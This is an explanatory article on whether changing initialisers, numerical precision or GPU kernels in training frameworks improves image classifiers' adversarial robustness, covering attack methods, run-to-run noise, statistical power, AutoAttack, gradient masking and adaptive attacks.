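# Whether changing initialisers, numerical precision or kernels in training improves adversarial robustness

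## What a framework decides and what adversarial robustness means

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs, within stated limits, to make it fail. Most research on it studies neural networks that classify images, and most attempts to improve it change the training images or the training objective. A network also depends on its framework, the library (such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX) that programmers use to define, train and run it. The framework supplies whatever the programmer leaves unspecified, including the rule for setting the network's starting weights (the initialiser), the number format for its arithmetic (the precision) and the low-level routines that carry out each operation on a particular chip (the kernels).

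In 2019 Guo and colleagues found that the same network differed in adversarial robustness when trained in different frameworks. They asked whether engineers could raise robustness by changing the framework itself. Trying this requires knowing what an attacker does to an image and where the framework's choices affect training.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a change people can hardly see. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's prediction error. The same change could fool a second network trained on different images. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

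The perturbation budget, written ε, is the limit on how much the attacker may alter an input. Researchers usually test robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, which the software rescales from 0–255 to 0–1. The customary budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. The attacker may therefore change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, or about 3% of the range.

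*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses this budget for CIFAR-10 and half of it for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. Both values come from earlier work, where researchers chose them so that no permitted change should alter the correct label. Under the leaderboard's definition, an attack on an image x with correct label y succeeds if some perturbation δ within the budget makes the classifier rank another class above y. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such δ exists. Computing that share exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. The resulting share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it.

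*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the damage done by a 3% change to the largely linear behaviour of networks. A single unit multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every product increases and the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring sign. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so with ε = 8/255 the sum grows by about 96m, although no input changes by more than about 3%. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

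### Gradient attacks

For a whole network the attacker needs to know which way to push each pixel, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network with weights θ is on image x. Its gradient with respect to x gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses one step:

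x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Every value moves by the full budget, up or down. This is the best possible attack if the loss really is linear across the permitted range, and a poor one where the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which here means clipping any value that differs from the original image by more than ε back to the edge of the budget. Attackers usually start PGD from a random point within the budget.

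### Adversarial training

Standard training uses only unaltered images, whereas adversarial training uses images that an attack has just perturbed against the network's current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial training with FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, allowing a large change of up to 0.25 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale. Their network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead trained with random noise, adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel, the error rate was still 86.2%. This control is relevant to numerical precision because low-precision arithmetic also introduces small errors during training. Rounding inside a network differs from noise on pixels, but anyone who argues that rounding makes a network more robust has to explain why it would work better than this noise did.

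Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form, a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. They solved the inner part approximately with PGD, then updated the weights as if the perturbed images were ordinary data. By Danskin's theorem, this moves the weights in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, so the evidence that the method works is experimental. The loss on perturbed images fell steadily through training. Networks trained against FGSM at the larger budgets fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

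Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The same network faced all three attacks, so the difference of about ten percentage points in measured robustness came only from the strength of the attack.

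Results have improved considerably since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tabulated the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255, which uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The models' mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier from standard training. A gain of a point or two from a framework-level change would be worth having, but it would be small compared with the gains that larger networks, extra data and better training methods have already brought.

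### One training step, from the framework's side

Before training starts, the framework draws each layer's weights once from a random distribution whose shape and spread the initialiser sets. After that, the draw matters only through its effect on the course training takes.

The framework then takes a batch of, say, 128 images. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. The framework calls a kernel for each of these operations, often from the chip maker's library. The choice of precision determines the format in which the kernel reads its inputs and the format, either the same or wider, in which it accumulates the sums. After the forward pass, the framework computes the loss, and the backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute gradients, usually with a separate set of kernels.

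In adversarial training the first gradients are for the attack. With Mądry and colleagues' settings, seven forward and backward passes go into perturbing the images before an eighth supplies the gradient for the weights. The update, as *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives it for a batch of N images, is

θ ← θ − η · (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇_θ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ*), yᵢ)

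where f_θ is the network, η is the learning rate and δᵢ* is the perturbation that the attack found for image i.

Kernels and precision therefore affect both what the network learns and the attack that generates its training examples. In theory, the sign function makes the attack sensitive to small numerical differences. A pixel whose gradient is very close to zero still moves by a full step, so a rounding error that flips the sign moves that pixel in the opposite direction. A gradient too small for the number format becomes exactly zero, and the pixel does not move.

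### Number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. Its exponent bits set the range the format covers, and its fraction bits set how finely that range is divided. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their magnitude, so the table gives the gap just above 1.

| Format | Exponent / fraction bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 / 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
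| TF32 | 8 / 10 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00098 |
| FP16 | 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 / 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| INT8 | none (integers −128 to 127 times a scale) | 127 × scale | one scale unit, everywhere |

TF32 is a format for multiplication on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). The numbers are stored in memory as FP32, and the hardware reads only the first ten fraction bits of each when multiplying.

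For pixel values between 0.5 and 1, adjacent BF16 numbers are 1/256 apart, almost exactly one grey level (1/255), so an attacker's budget of 8/255 covers about eight BF16 steps. In the E4M3 version of FP8, the gap in that range is 1/16, about twice the budget. A pixel in that range and its perturbed version can therefore round to the same E4M3 number, or to two numbers that differ by more than the budget.

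Weights have the same problem. An update of 0.001 to a BF16 weight near 0.5 has no effect, because the result rounds back to the old value. This is one reason for mixed precision, in which most arithmetic uses 16 or 8 bits while sensitive quantities, often including a master copy of the weights, stay in 32 bits.

### Why the order of addition matters

Rounding happens after every operation, so a sum can depend on the order in which a kernel adds its terms. For example, FP16 can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. If a kernel computes 2,048 + 1 + 1 from left to right, the first addition gives 2,049, which is halfway between two representable numbers and rounds down to 2,048 under the usual tie-breaking rule. The second addition does the same, so the answer is 2,048. If the kernel adds the two 1s first, it gets 2,048 + 2 = 2,050, which is exact. The same happens in FP32 with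 16,777,216 + 1 + 1.

A GPU splits a long sum among many threads, and different kernels split it differently. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same FP32 matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, using NVIDIA's standard library. None of the seven test cases gave bit-for-bit identical results on all three. When two GPUs gave different results, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. They also tested autotuning, in which software times several candidate kernels and keeps the fastest. It chose the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one of the nine shapes, because timing noise can change which of several nearly equal candidates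 measures fastest.

Even a single kernel's output can vary from run to run if its threads add their partial results in the order they finish. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, simulated this by shuffling lists of 64-bit numbers before adding them. With a million numbers, the total changed by two or three parts in 10¹⁵.

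Differences of this size are thousands of times smaller than the attacker's budget, and in one pass through a network they can change the predicted class only for an input that was already on the edge between two classes. If the choice of FP32 kernel affects robustness at all, it is presumably through training, where each update builds on the last. Shanmugavelu and colleagues point out that training amplifies small differences. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. But a different model is not necessarily a more robust one. A new kernel may have no more effect than a new random seed, so a claimed gain has to exceed the ordinary variation between runs.

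PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) states that mathematically identical computations are not guaranteed to give bitwise identical results.

### Defaults that differ without notice

The clearest catalogue of framework differences comes from people who were trying to get rid of them. AlgoPerf is a competition that times training algorithms on a fixed set of tasks, and it accepts entries in both JAX and PyTorch. Its organisers therefore had to make the two versions of each task compute the same thing. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, describe what stood in the way:

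- For linear layers, JAX draws the starting weights by a rule called lecun_normal and PyTorch by one called kaiming_uniform. The distributions differ in shape and in spread. PyTorch had no built-in lecun_normal, so the organisers wrote their own.
- For GELU, a smooth activation function that many networks apply between layers, JAX by default uses an approximation based on the hyperbolic tangent, while PyTorch computes the exact function. The two curves differ by less than 0.001 everywhere.
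- Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values by their standard deviation and includes a small constant, also written ε but unrelated to the attacker's budget, to avoid division by zero. The two frameworks set different default constants.

Nobody has to choose any of these. In Flax, a neural-network library for JAX, a programmer can create a linear layer by giving nothing but its number of outputs. The signature in Flax's *Layers* shows the initialiser and the precision as further arguments with defaults already filled in. (Flax calls the weight matrix a "kernel", so its argument kernel_init sets the initialiser and has nothing to do with kernels in the sense of GPU routines.)

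Defaults also change between versions of one framework. PyTorch allowed TF32 in matrix multiplication by default from version 1.7 to 1.11 and disallowed it from 1.12 on. Upgrading across that change on a recent NVIDIA GPU altered the arithmetic of every FP32 matrix multiplication, with no change to the user's code. An older edition of PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* warned that, with TF32 on, multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix could return something other than the original. Convolutions have a separate TF32 setting, which is on by default according to MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*, a guide for a medical-imaging library built on PyTorch. An "FP32" baseline for a convolutional network may therefore be a TF32 baseline, which anyone comparing precisions should check first. Cooper and colleagues note that kernels written in Triton, a separate language for GPU code, ignore PyTorch's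 setting and need their own.

Kernels differ mainly in speed, but they can also differ in the results they compute. PyTorch's kernel for the LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, halved the running time of one AlgoPerf speech task relative to JAX, and JAX later gained a comparable kernel. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report that they have since disabled the faster JAX kernel because it calculated gradients wrongly. Such a bug would change what a network learns and misdirect any attack that relied on the same gradients.

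### What counts as a framework-level setting

From here on, a framework-level setting means a choice of kernel, initialiser or precision that leaves the architecture, data and training objective unchanged. The starting weights of a linear layer clearly qualify, as does the choice between two GELU routines that compute the same function to within a thousandth. The constant in layer normalisation is a borderline case because it is part of the layer's formula, so changing it changes the function the network computes. Holding it fixed in a comparison is safer than testing it as a framework-level setting.

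Making a network wider does not count as a framework decision, even though it means changing only one argument in the code. Mądry and colleagues found that width matters so much in adversarial training that their smallest networks assigned every image to the same class. Switching from FGSM to PGD in training does not count either, since it alters the examples the network learns from.

A setting used during training affects the weights, whereas one applied only when the finished network runs changes just the arithmetic around them. An engineer can load the trained weights into another framework and run them in plain FP32 with ordinary kernels, and any real gain in robustness from training should largely remain. Run-time settings can still affect results. Cooper and colleagues cite measurements in which a language model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across twelve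 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with BF16 arithmetic and no retraining. But a run-time setting can also look like a defence merely because it spoils the gradients that an attack needs, a defect called gradient masking. Quantisation-aware training, which rounds weights or activations to a few levels in the forward pass, usually keeps the rounding when the network runs, so an experimenter has to test the trained weights with and without it to learn where a gain came from.

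## How to tell whether a setting improved robustness

Suppose a network has a robust accuracy of 51.0% when trained with a new initialiser and 50.5% when trained with the old one. The difference may come from the initialiser, from random variation between training runs, or from an attack that happens to work less well on the new network. A fair test has to rule out the last two explanations.

### The procedure

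An "arm" here means all the training runs that share one value of the setting under test.

1. Fix the data order and the starting weights. Save the starting weights to a file and load the same file in both arms. Use separate random-number generators for the weights, the shuffling of images and the random starts of the training attack. With a single generator, an initialiser that draws more random numbers also changes the order of the images, so the arms differ in two ways. When the initialiser itself is under test the weights cannot match, but the arms can often use the same random draw at different scales.
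2. Change one setting. Keep the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and library versions the same, and check defaults such as TF32.
3. Train several seeds in each arm. Choose which checkpoint to keep by its accuracy on held-out validation images, never on the test images.
4. Attack every network strongly, with the same software for both arms. Croce and colleagues noticed that changing the version of PyTorch and of its image library, torchvision, moved one ImageNet model's accuracy on unaltered images by up to 0.16%. On their 5,000 images that is eight images.
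5. Compare the average of each arm with the spread between runs, and publish the result of every run.

### Noise from seeds and noise from tooling

Fixing the seed does not make two training runs the same. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the variation between runs comes from each of two sources, which they called algorithmic noise and tooling noise. Algorithmic noise is the deliberate randomness in drawing starting weights, shuffling data and cropping images. Tooling noise is the variation in rounding that occurs when a GPU adds numbers in a different order.

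They trained networks in TensorFlow under four conditions. One left both sources of noise on, as in ordinary training. Another kept the algorithmic noise and forced the software to use deterministic kernels. A third did the reverse, fixing every seed and leaving the kernels alone. The control switched off both. Each condition had ten runs, or five on ImageNet. On an NVIDIA V100 GPU, the standard deviation of test accuracy, in percentage points, was:

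| Network and data | Both sources | Algorithmic only | Tooling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

ResNets are a standard family of image classifiers, and the number in each name is the number of layers. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the order of the last two columns changes from one GPU to another, so the table is not enough to tell which source is larger. But it does show that tooling noise alone can produce about as much variation as a new seed. The effects of the two sources are also not additive, since removing one often leaves the total variation almost unchanged.

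Runs with similar overall accuracy can still differ in many of their predictions. Zhuang and colleagues measured churn, the share of test images on which two trained networks give different predictions. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, churn was 14.89% with algorithmic noise alone. With tooling noise alone, where runs had identical seeds, initial weights and data order, it was 14.68%, or about one image in seven. The standard deviation of accuracy on single classes was up to 4 times that of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 and up to 23 times on CIFAR-100. Showing that a setting helps on particular classes therefore takes many more runs than showing that it improves overall accuracy.

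Tooling noise disappeared on Google's TPU chips, which execute operations in a fixed order. But Zhuang and colleagues also trained ten small networks on a TPU with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in a single batch, changing only the order of the images within it, and the networks still diverged. The order doesn't mathematically affect the gradient, so the divergence came from rounding alone.

Matching the seeds in the first step of the procedure prevents accidental differences between the arms, but it probably does not keep paired networks close to each other. A new kernel or number format changes the rounding from the first training step, and the runs then drift apart as they do under tooling noise.

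Deterministic kernels make each run repeatable but can slow training. On a V100, they raised GPU time to 101% of normal for MobileNet, a small network for phones, and to 185% for the much heavier VGG-19. For one test network with large 7 × 7 filters, GPU time rose to 241% on the V100 and 746% on the older P100. The slowdown arises because deterministic mode restricts the software to fewer kernels. Deterministic mode is therefore a framework-level setting in its own right, and it should be the same in both arms of a comparison.

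### How much robust accuracy varies between runs

Zhuang and colleagues did not test their networks against attacks. Evidence on how much robust accuracy varies between runs is scattered through the appendices of papers about training methods. Most of it points to a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points for ordinary adversarial training of small networks. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five repeats of adversarial training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack averaged 52.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) lists five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with few images in some classes: 22.42%, 22.23%, 22.27%, 22.12% and 22.52%. The standard deviation is 0.15 points, but the best and worst runs differ by 0.4 points.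 *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes both clean and robust accuracy as fairly insensitive to the random starting weights, based on five seeds.

Larger spreads appear in fast adversarial training, which saves time by training against a one-step attack such as FGSM. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results from three seeds for a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, under AutoAttack. The spread was between 0.37 and 0.68 points at a perturbation budget of 2/255, depending on the method, and reached 0.89 at 10/255.

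Fast training can also fail through a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training. One of Pan's methods collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With a safeguard that resets the weights to their running average when validation robustness drops, none of four runs collapsed, and they scored 50.45% under AutoAttack with a spread of 0.20.

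Average robust accuracy means little when half of the runs end near 50% and the other half near zero. With two runs per setting, one collapse in the baseline and none in the new setting would make the new setting look 25 points better. The results should report the number of collapses separately. Comparing those counts also takes a fair number of runs, because if half of all runs collapse, four runs in a row will still succeed by chance one time in sixteen.

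Certified accuracy can vary much more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST from different seeds with standard training, stopping each at 99.4% test accuracy. They ran a verifier on 100 test images per network. A verifier tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the prediction. At a budget of 0.007, it succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while the networks' ordinary accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. On a second task, spotting frost in photographs of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

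Le and Cao compared these figures with eleven papers that claim to improve certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper was between 2 and 10 points, and none gave a confidence interval. The comparison is not quite fair, since those papers use methods designed for certification and Le and Cao's networks had only standard training. Le and Cao's MNIST budget also lies where the average score falls steeply, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so networks that tolerate slightly different amounts of change can get very different scores. It is therefore better to report several budgets and to measure the spread for the training method actually in use.

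Picking the best seed doesn't solve the problem. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, but on the Mars images it fell as low as 0.31.

### How many runs

Let s be the standard deviation between runs that differ only in seed, and d the true gain from the new setting. With n runs per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80%. Solving d = 2.8 · s√(2/n) for n gives

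n ≈ 16 s² / d²

If s is 0.3 points and the gain is 0.5, then n = 16 × 0.09 / 0.25 = 5.8, so each arm needs six runs. This formula is for a known s. An experimenter who estimates s from the same runs should add a seventh to each arm.

Because s is squared, the number of runs needed is very sensitive to it. For the same half-point gain, an s of 0.2 requires three runs per arm, while an s of 0.9 requires 52. The formula also gives the smallest gain that n runs per arm can reliably detect, which is about 4s/√n. With three seeds per arm, a common number in this literature, that is 0.7 points when s is 0.3. With one run per arm, it is 1.2 points at best, and there is no way to estimate s.

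Matching seeds might reduce the number of runs needed. If each run in one arm is paired with a run in the other that has the same starting weights and data order, the experimenter can analyse the differences within pairs. This takes about 8 s_D²/d² pairs, where s_D is the standard deviation of those differences. If paired runs are no more alike than unpaired ones, s_D² equals 2s² and pairing saves no runs. The churn that Zhuang and colleagues measured suggests that this will often happen, but s_D is easy to calculate once the runs are finished.

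### How many test images

The test images are a sample. If a network's robust accuracy is p, measuring it on N images gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). When p is 50%, this is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 for CIFAR-10's full test set of 10,000. More seeds do not remove this error, because every network is tested on the same images.

Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise than those figures suggest, because images that defeat both networks or neither don't affect the difference. For a small gain, the standard error of the difference is about √(c/N), where c is the share of images on which exactly one network withstands the attack and N is the number of images. If c is 10%, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point with 1,000 images and 0.3 with 10,000. A test on 1,000 images therefore cannot establish a half-point gain, even with unlimited training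 runs.

Strong attacks are slow, which tempts people to test on fewer images. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports that running two of AutoAttack's main components against a WideResNet-28-10 took about 2,100 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. At that rate, attacking twelve such networks, six per arm, would take about seven hours, a modest addition to the compute needed to train them.

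### What AutoAttack does

A poor choice of PGD's step size, number of steps or loss function makes a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack removes most of this choice by fixing the settings of its four attacks, and it skips any image that an earlier attack has already caused the network to misclassify.

Two of the four are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it goes. One version maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the raw scores z that a network gives each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. For an image with correct label y, the basic form of the DLR loss is

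DLR = − (z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin by which the correct class leads. Dividing by a gap between logits means that multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, whereas cross-entropy would change drastically. In its standard form AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to push the image towards one particular wrong class at a time.

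The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an input that moves it across the boundary between classes. The fourth, Square, is a black-box attack that uses no gradients and tries random changes to see which ones make the model perform worse.

The attack's loss function can change measured robust accuracy by about three points. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked one CIFAR-10 network with three variants of APGD and measured robust accuracy of 70.28% with cross-entropy loss, 68.23% with untargeted DLR and 67.29% with targeted DLR. The cross-entropy attack took 272 seconds and the targeted DLR attack took 1,938, so the faster attack is useful for screening but not for a final result. A framework-level setting that only weakened the cross-entropy attack could appear to improve robustness by up to three points in a careless test.

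*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports that AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten points. The attack's own randomness is not a worry, because Croce and colleagues repeated it with four seeds on each of four models and found very small fluctuations.

### Gradient masking, and the case of defensive distillation

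AutoAttack can still fail, most often because gradient masking has made the gradients it uses unreliable. Masking is the main risk when testing framework-level settings, because a number format alone can cause it.

The classic example is defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s. The defender trains one network, uses its output probabilities as labels for a second, and deploys the second. Both networks are trained with their logits divided by a temperature T, for example 100, before the softmax, and T is set back to 1 at test time. Attacks that easily fooled ordinary networks mostly failed against the deployed network.

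In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that the protection from defensive distillation was an artefact of 32-bit arithmetic. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. If the correct class leads by 5 after the division, it leads by 500 when the division is removed at test time, and the softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in FP32 is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). Here all of these differences are exactly zero, so the gradient at every pixel is also zero and a gradient-based attack doesn't change the image.

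The fix is to divide the logits by T again before computing the attack's loss, or to use a loss on the logits themselves. This leaves the network unchanged, and the attack then shows that the distilled network is no harder to fool than an ordinary one. In the example above, running the attack in 64-bit arithmetic would also have exposed the problem, because that format can represent 10⁻²¹⁷. In FP16, a logit lead of about 17 causes the same underflow.

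Masking can also arise in training methods that are otherwise sound. Talluri cites work from 2025 that found masking in TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, at certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting. A change of precision or initialiser could conceivably cause masking in a borderline run, which would look like a gain in robustness.

Several symptoms give it away:

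- A weak attack reports rising robustness while a stronger one breaks the network. In Pan's collapsing runs, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% as ten-step PGD destroyed the model.
- A black-box attack does better than a gradient attack, although it has less information. Normally the order is the reverse. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 42% accuracy under PGD and 53% under a version that had to estimate its gradients from outputs alone.
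- Accuracy declines slowly as the budget grows and never reaches zero. At ε = 1 on a 0-to-1 scale the attacker can replace the whole image, so any accuracy that remains there is a failure of the attack.
- Perturbations made on a similar, unprotected network work better than perturbations made on the network itself.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Boytsov and colleagues show why such attacks are necessary. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the front network adversarially for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. When the classifier was a ResNet-18 with only standard training, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images stayed at 91%. Accuracy was 88% under a 50-step PGD attack with five restarts and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

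This robustness was illusory. The black-box attack Square reduced accuracy to 1%. Because the front part barely altered the images, Boytsov and colleagues could also compute gradients as if it were absent, and an attack using those gradients reduced accuracy to zero. They checked for numerical anomalies and found none. The network was smooth and differentiable throughout, and had none of the components that people usually blame for gradient masking.

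They then made the defence harder to attack by combining three such networks and picking one at random for every query. To create the strongest illusion of robustness, they used classifiers adversarially trained at a small budget of 2/255. On 500 test images, with an attack budget of 8/255, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy (±2.5) under AutoAttack's version for randomised defences with Square added. Accuracy fell to 18.2% (±3.6) under an adaptive attack that made the perturbations on the classifiers without their front parts, then fed the perturbed images to the full ensemble. Square presumably failed because it judges each trial change by comparing outputs, and randomly switching networks disturbs the comparison.

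For a framework-level setting, the equivalent attack is usually easy to construct. The attacker loads the trained weights into a plain FP32 version of the network, creates perturbations there, and applies them to the deployed network. If the deployed network rounds its activations, which can also mask gradients, the attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass and ignore it in the backward pass. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) took a similar approach to a classifier whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes. Wang attacked it through several substitute models, including the original classifier without the new component, to find the worst case.

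### Averaging over a defence's randomness

If a network behaves differently each time it runs, a gradient from a single run may point in a direction that does not help on the next. The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over K random draws r₁, …, r_K of the defence:

g = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(x; rₖ), y)

AutoAttack's version for randomised defences averages gradients over 20 random draws. Boytsov and colleagues tested the effect of averaging on an ensemble of three very different architectures with no front ends. After adversarial training at 2/255, the individual networks had an average accuracy of 30% under PGD. When the ensemble switched between them at random, its accuracy was 64% under PGD without averaging and 29% under AutoAttack with averaging. The apparent 34-point gain over the individual networks was therefore a measurement error.

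Twenty draws may be too few for noisier defences. Talluri proposes at least 50 draws for defences that clean images with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise). Researchers had overestimated the robustness of several such defences because they used too few draws and incorrect gradients.

Randomness can also be introduced by accident. In PyTorch, a network with dropout layers switches off random units on every pass while it is in training mode. Boytsov and colleagues point out that a network left in this mode by mistake behaves much like a randomised ensemble. If an experimenter forgets to switch the network in one arm to evaluation mode, that arm may well appear more robust.

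### How large a gain would be impressive

The best robust accuracy in an April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 73.71%. It belongs to a very large WideResNet that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained with the help of 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Bunzel tabulated a higher figure, 75.28%, which is the AutoAttack score for the same network after others modified it with MeanSparse, a method applied after training. An adaptive attack reduced the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, turning a 1.6-point gain under AutoAttack into a 0.6-point loss.

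The robust accuracy of other entries fell further. A network built on differential equations dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused perturbations from its underlying model. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench therefore lists the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack score and flags evaluations that may be unreliable.

The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, and at least one later result is higher. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the network in JAX on TPUs and converted it to PyTorch for testing, so its robustness did not depend on running in the framework used for training.

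Few people will test an initialiser on networks that large, so a more useful reference for small experiments is the best plain ResNet-18 on the list trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, which scores 52.48%. If a study's ResNet-18 baseline scores 45% and a new setting raises it to 48%, the setting may only be compensating for poor training.

Another useful comparison is with the effect of ordinary hyperparameters. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang and colleagues examined settings that papers on adversarial training often don't mention. They found that a slightly different weight decay (the strength with which training pulls weights towards zero) could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%, which is more than many new methods claim to gain. Their own WideResNet-34-20, trained with carefully chosen settings, has a robust accuracy of 54.39% on RobustBench.

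Wu and colleagues saw smaller shifts in a network trained on 50 million synthetic images. Changing the amount of label smoothing, which softens the training labels, moved AutoAttack accuracy between 70.52% and 71.07%. Changing the weight on robustness in the TRADES loss moved it between 70.69% and 71.31%. Tripling the training time raised it from 71.31% to 72.52%. They report one result per setting and don't show how much results vary between seeds, so the smallest of these differences may be noise.

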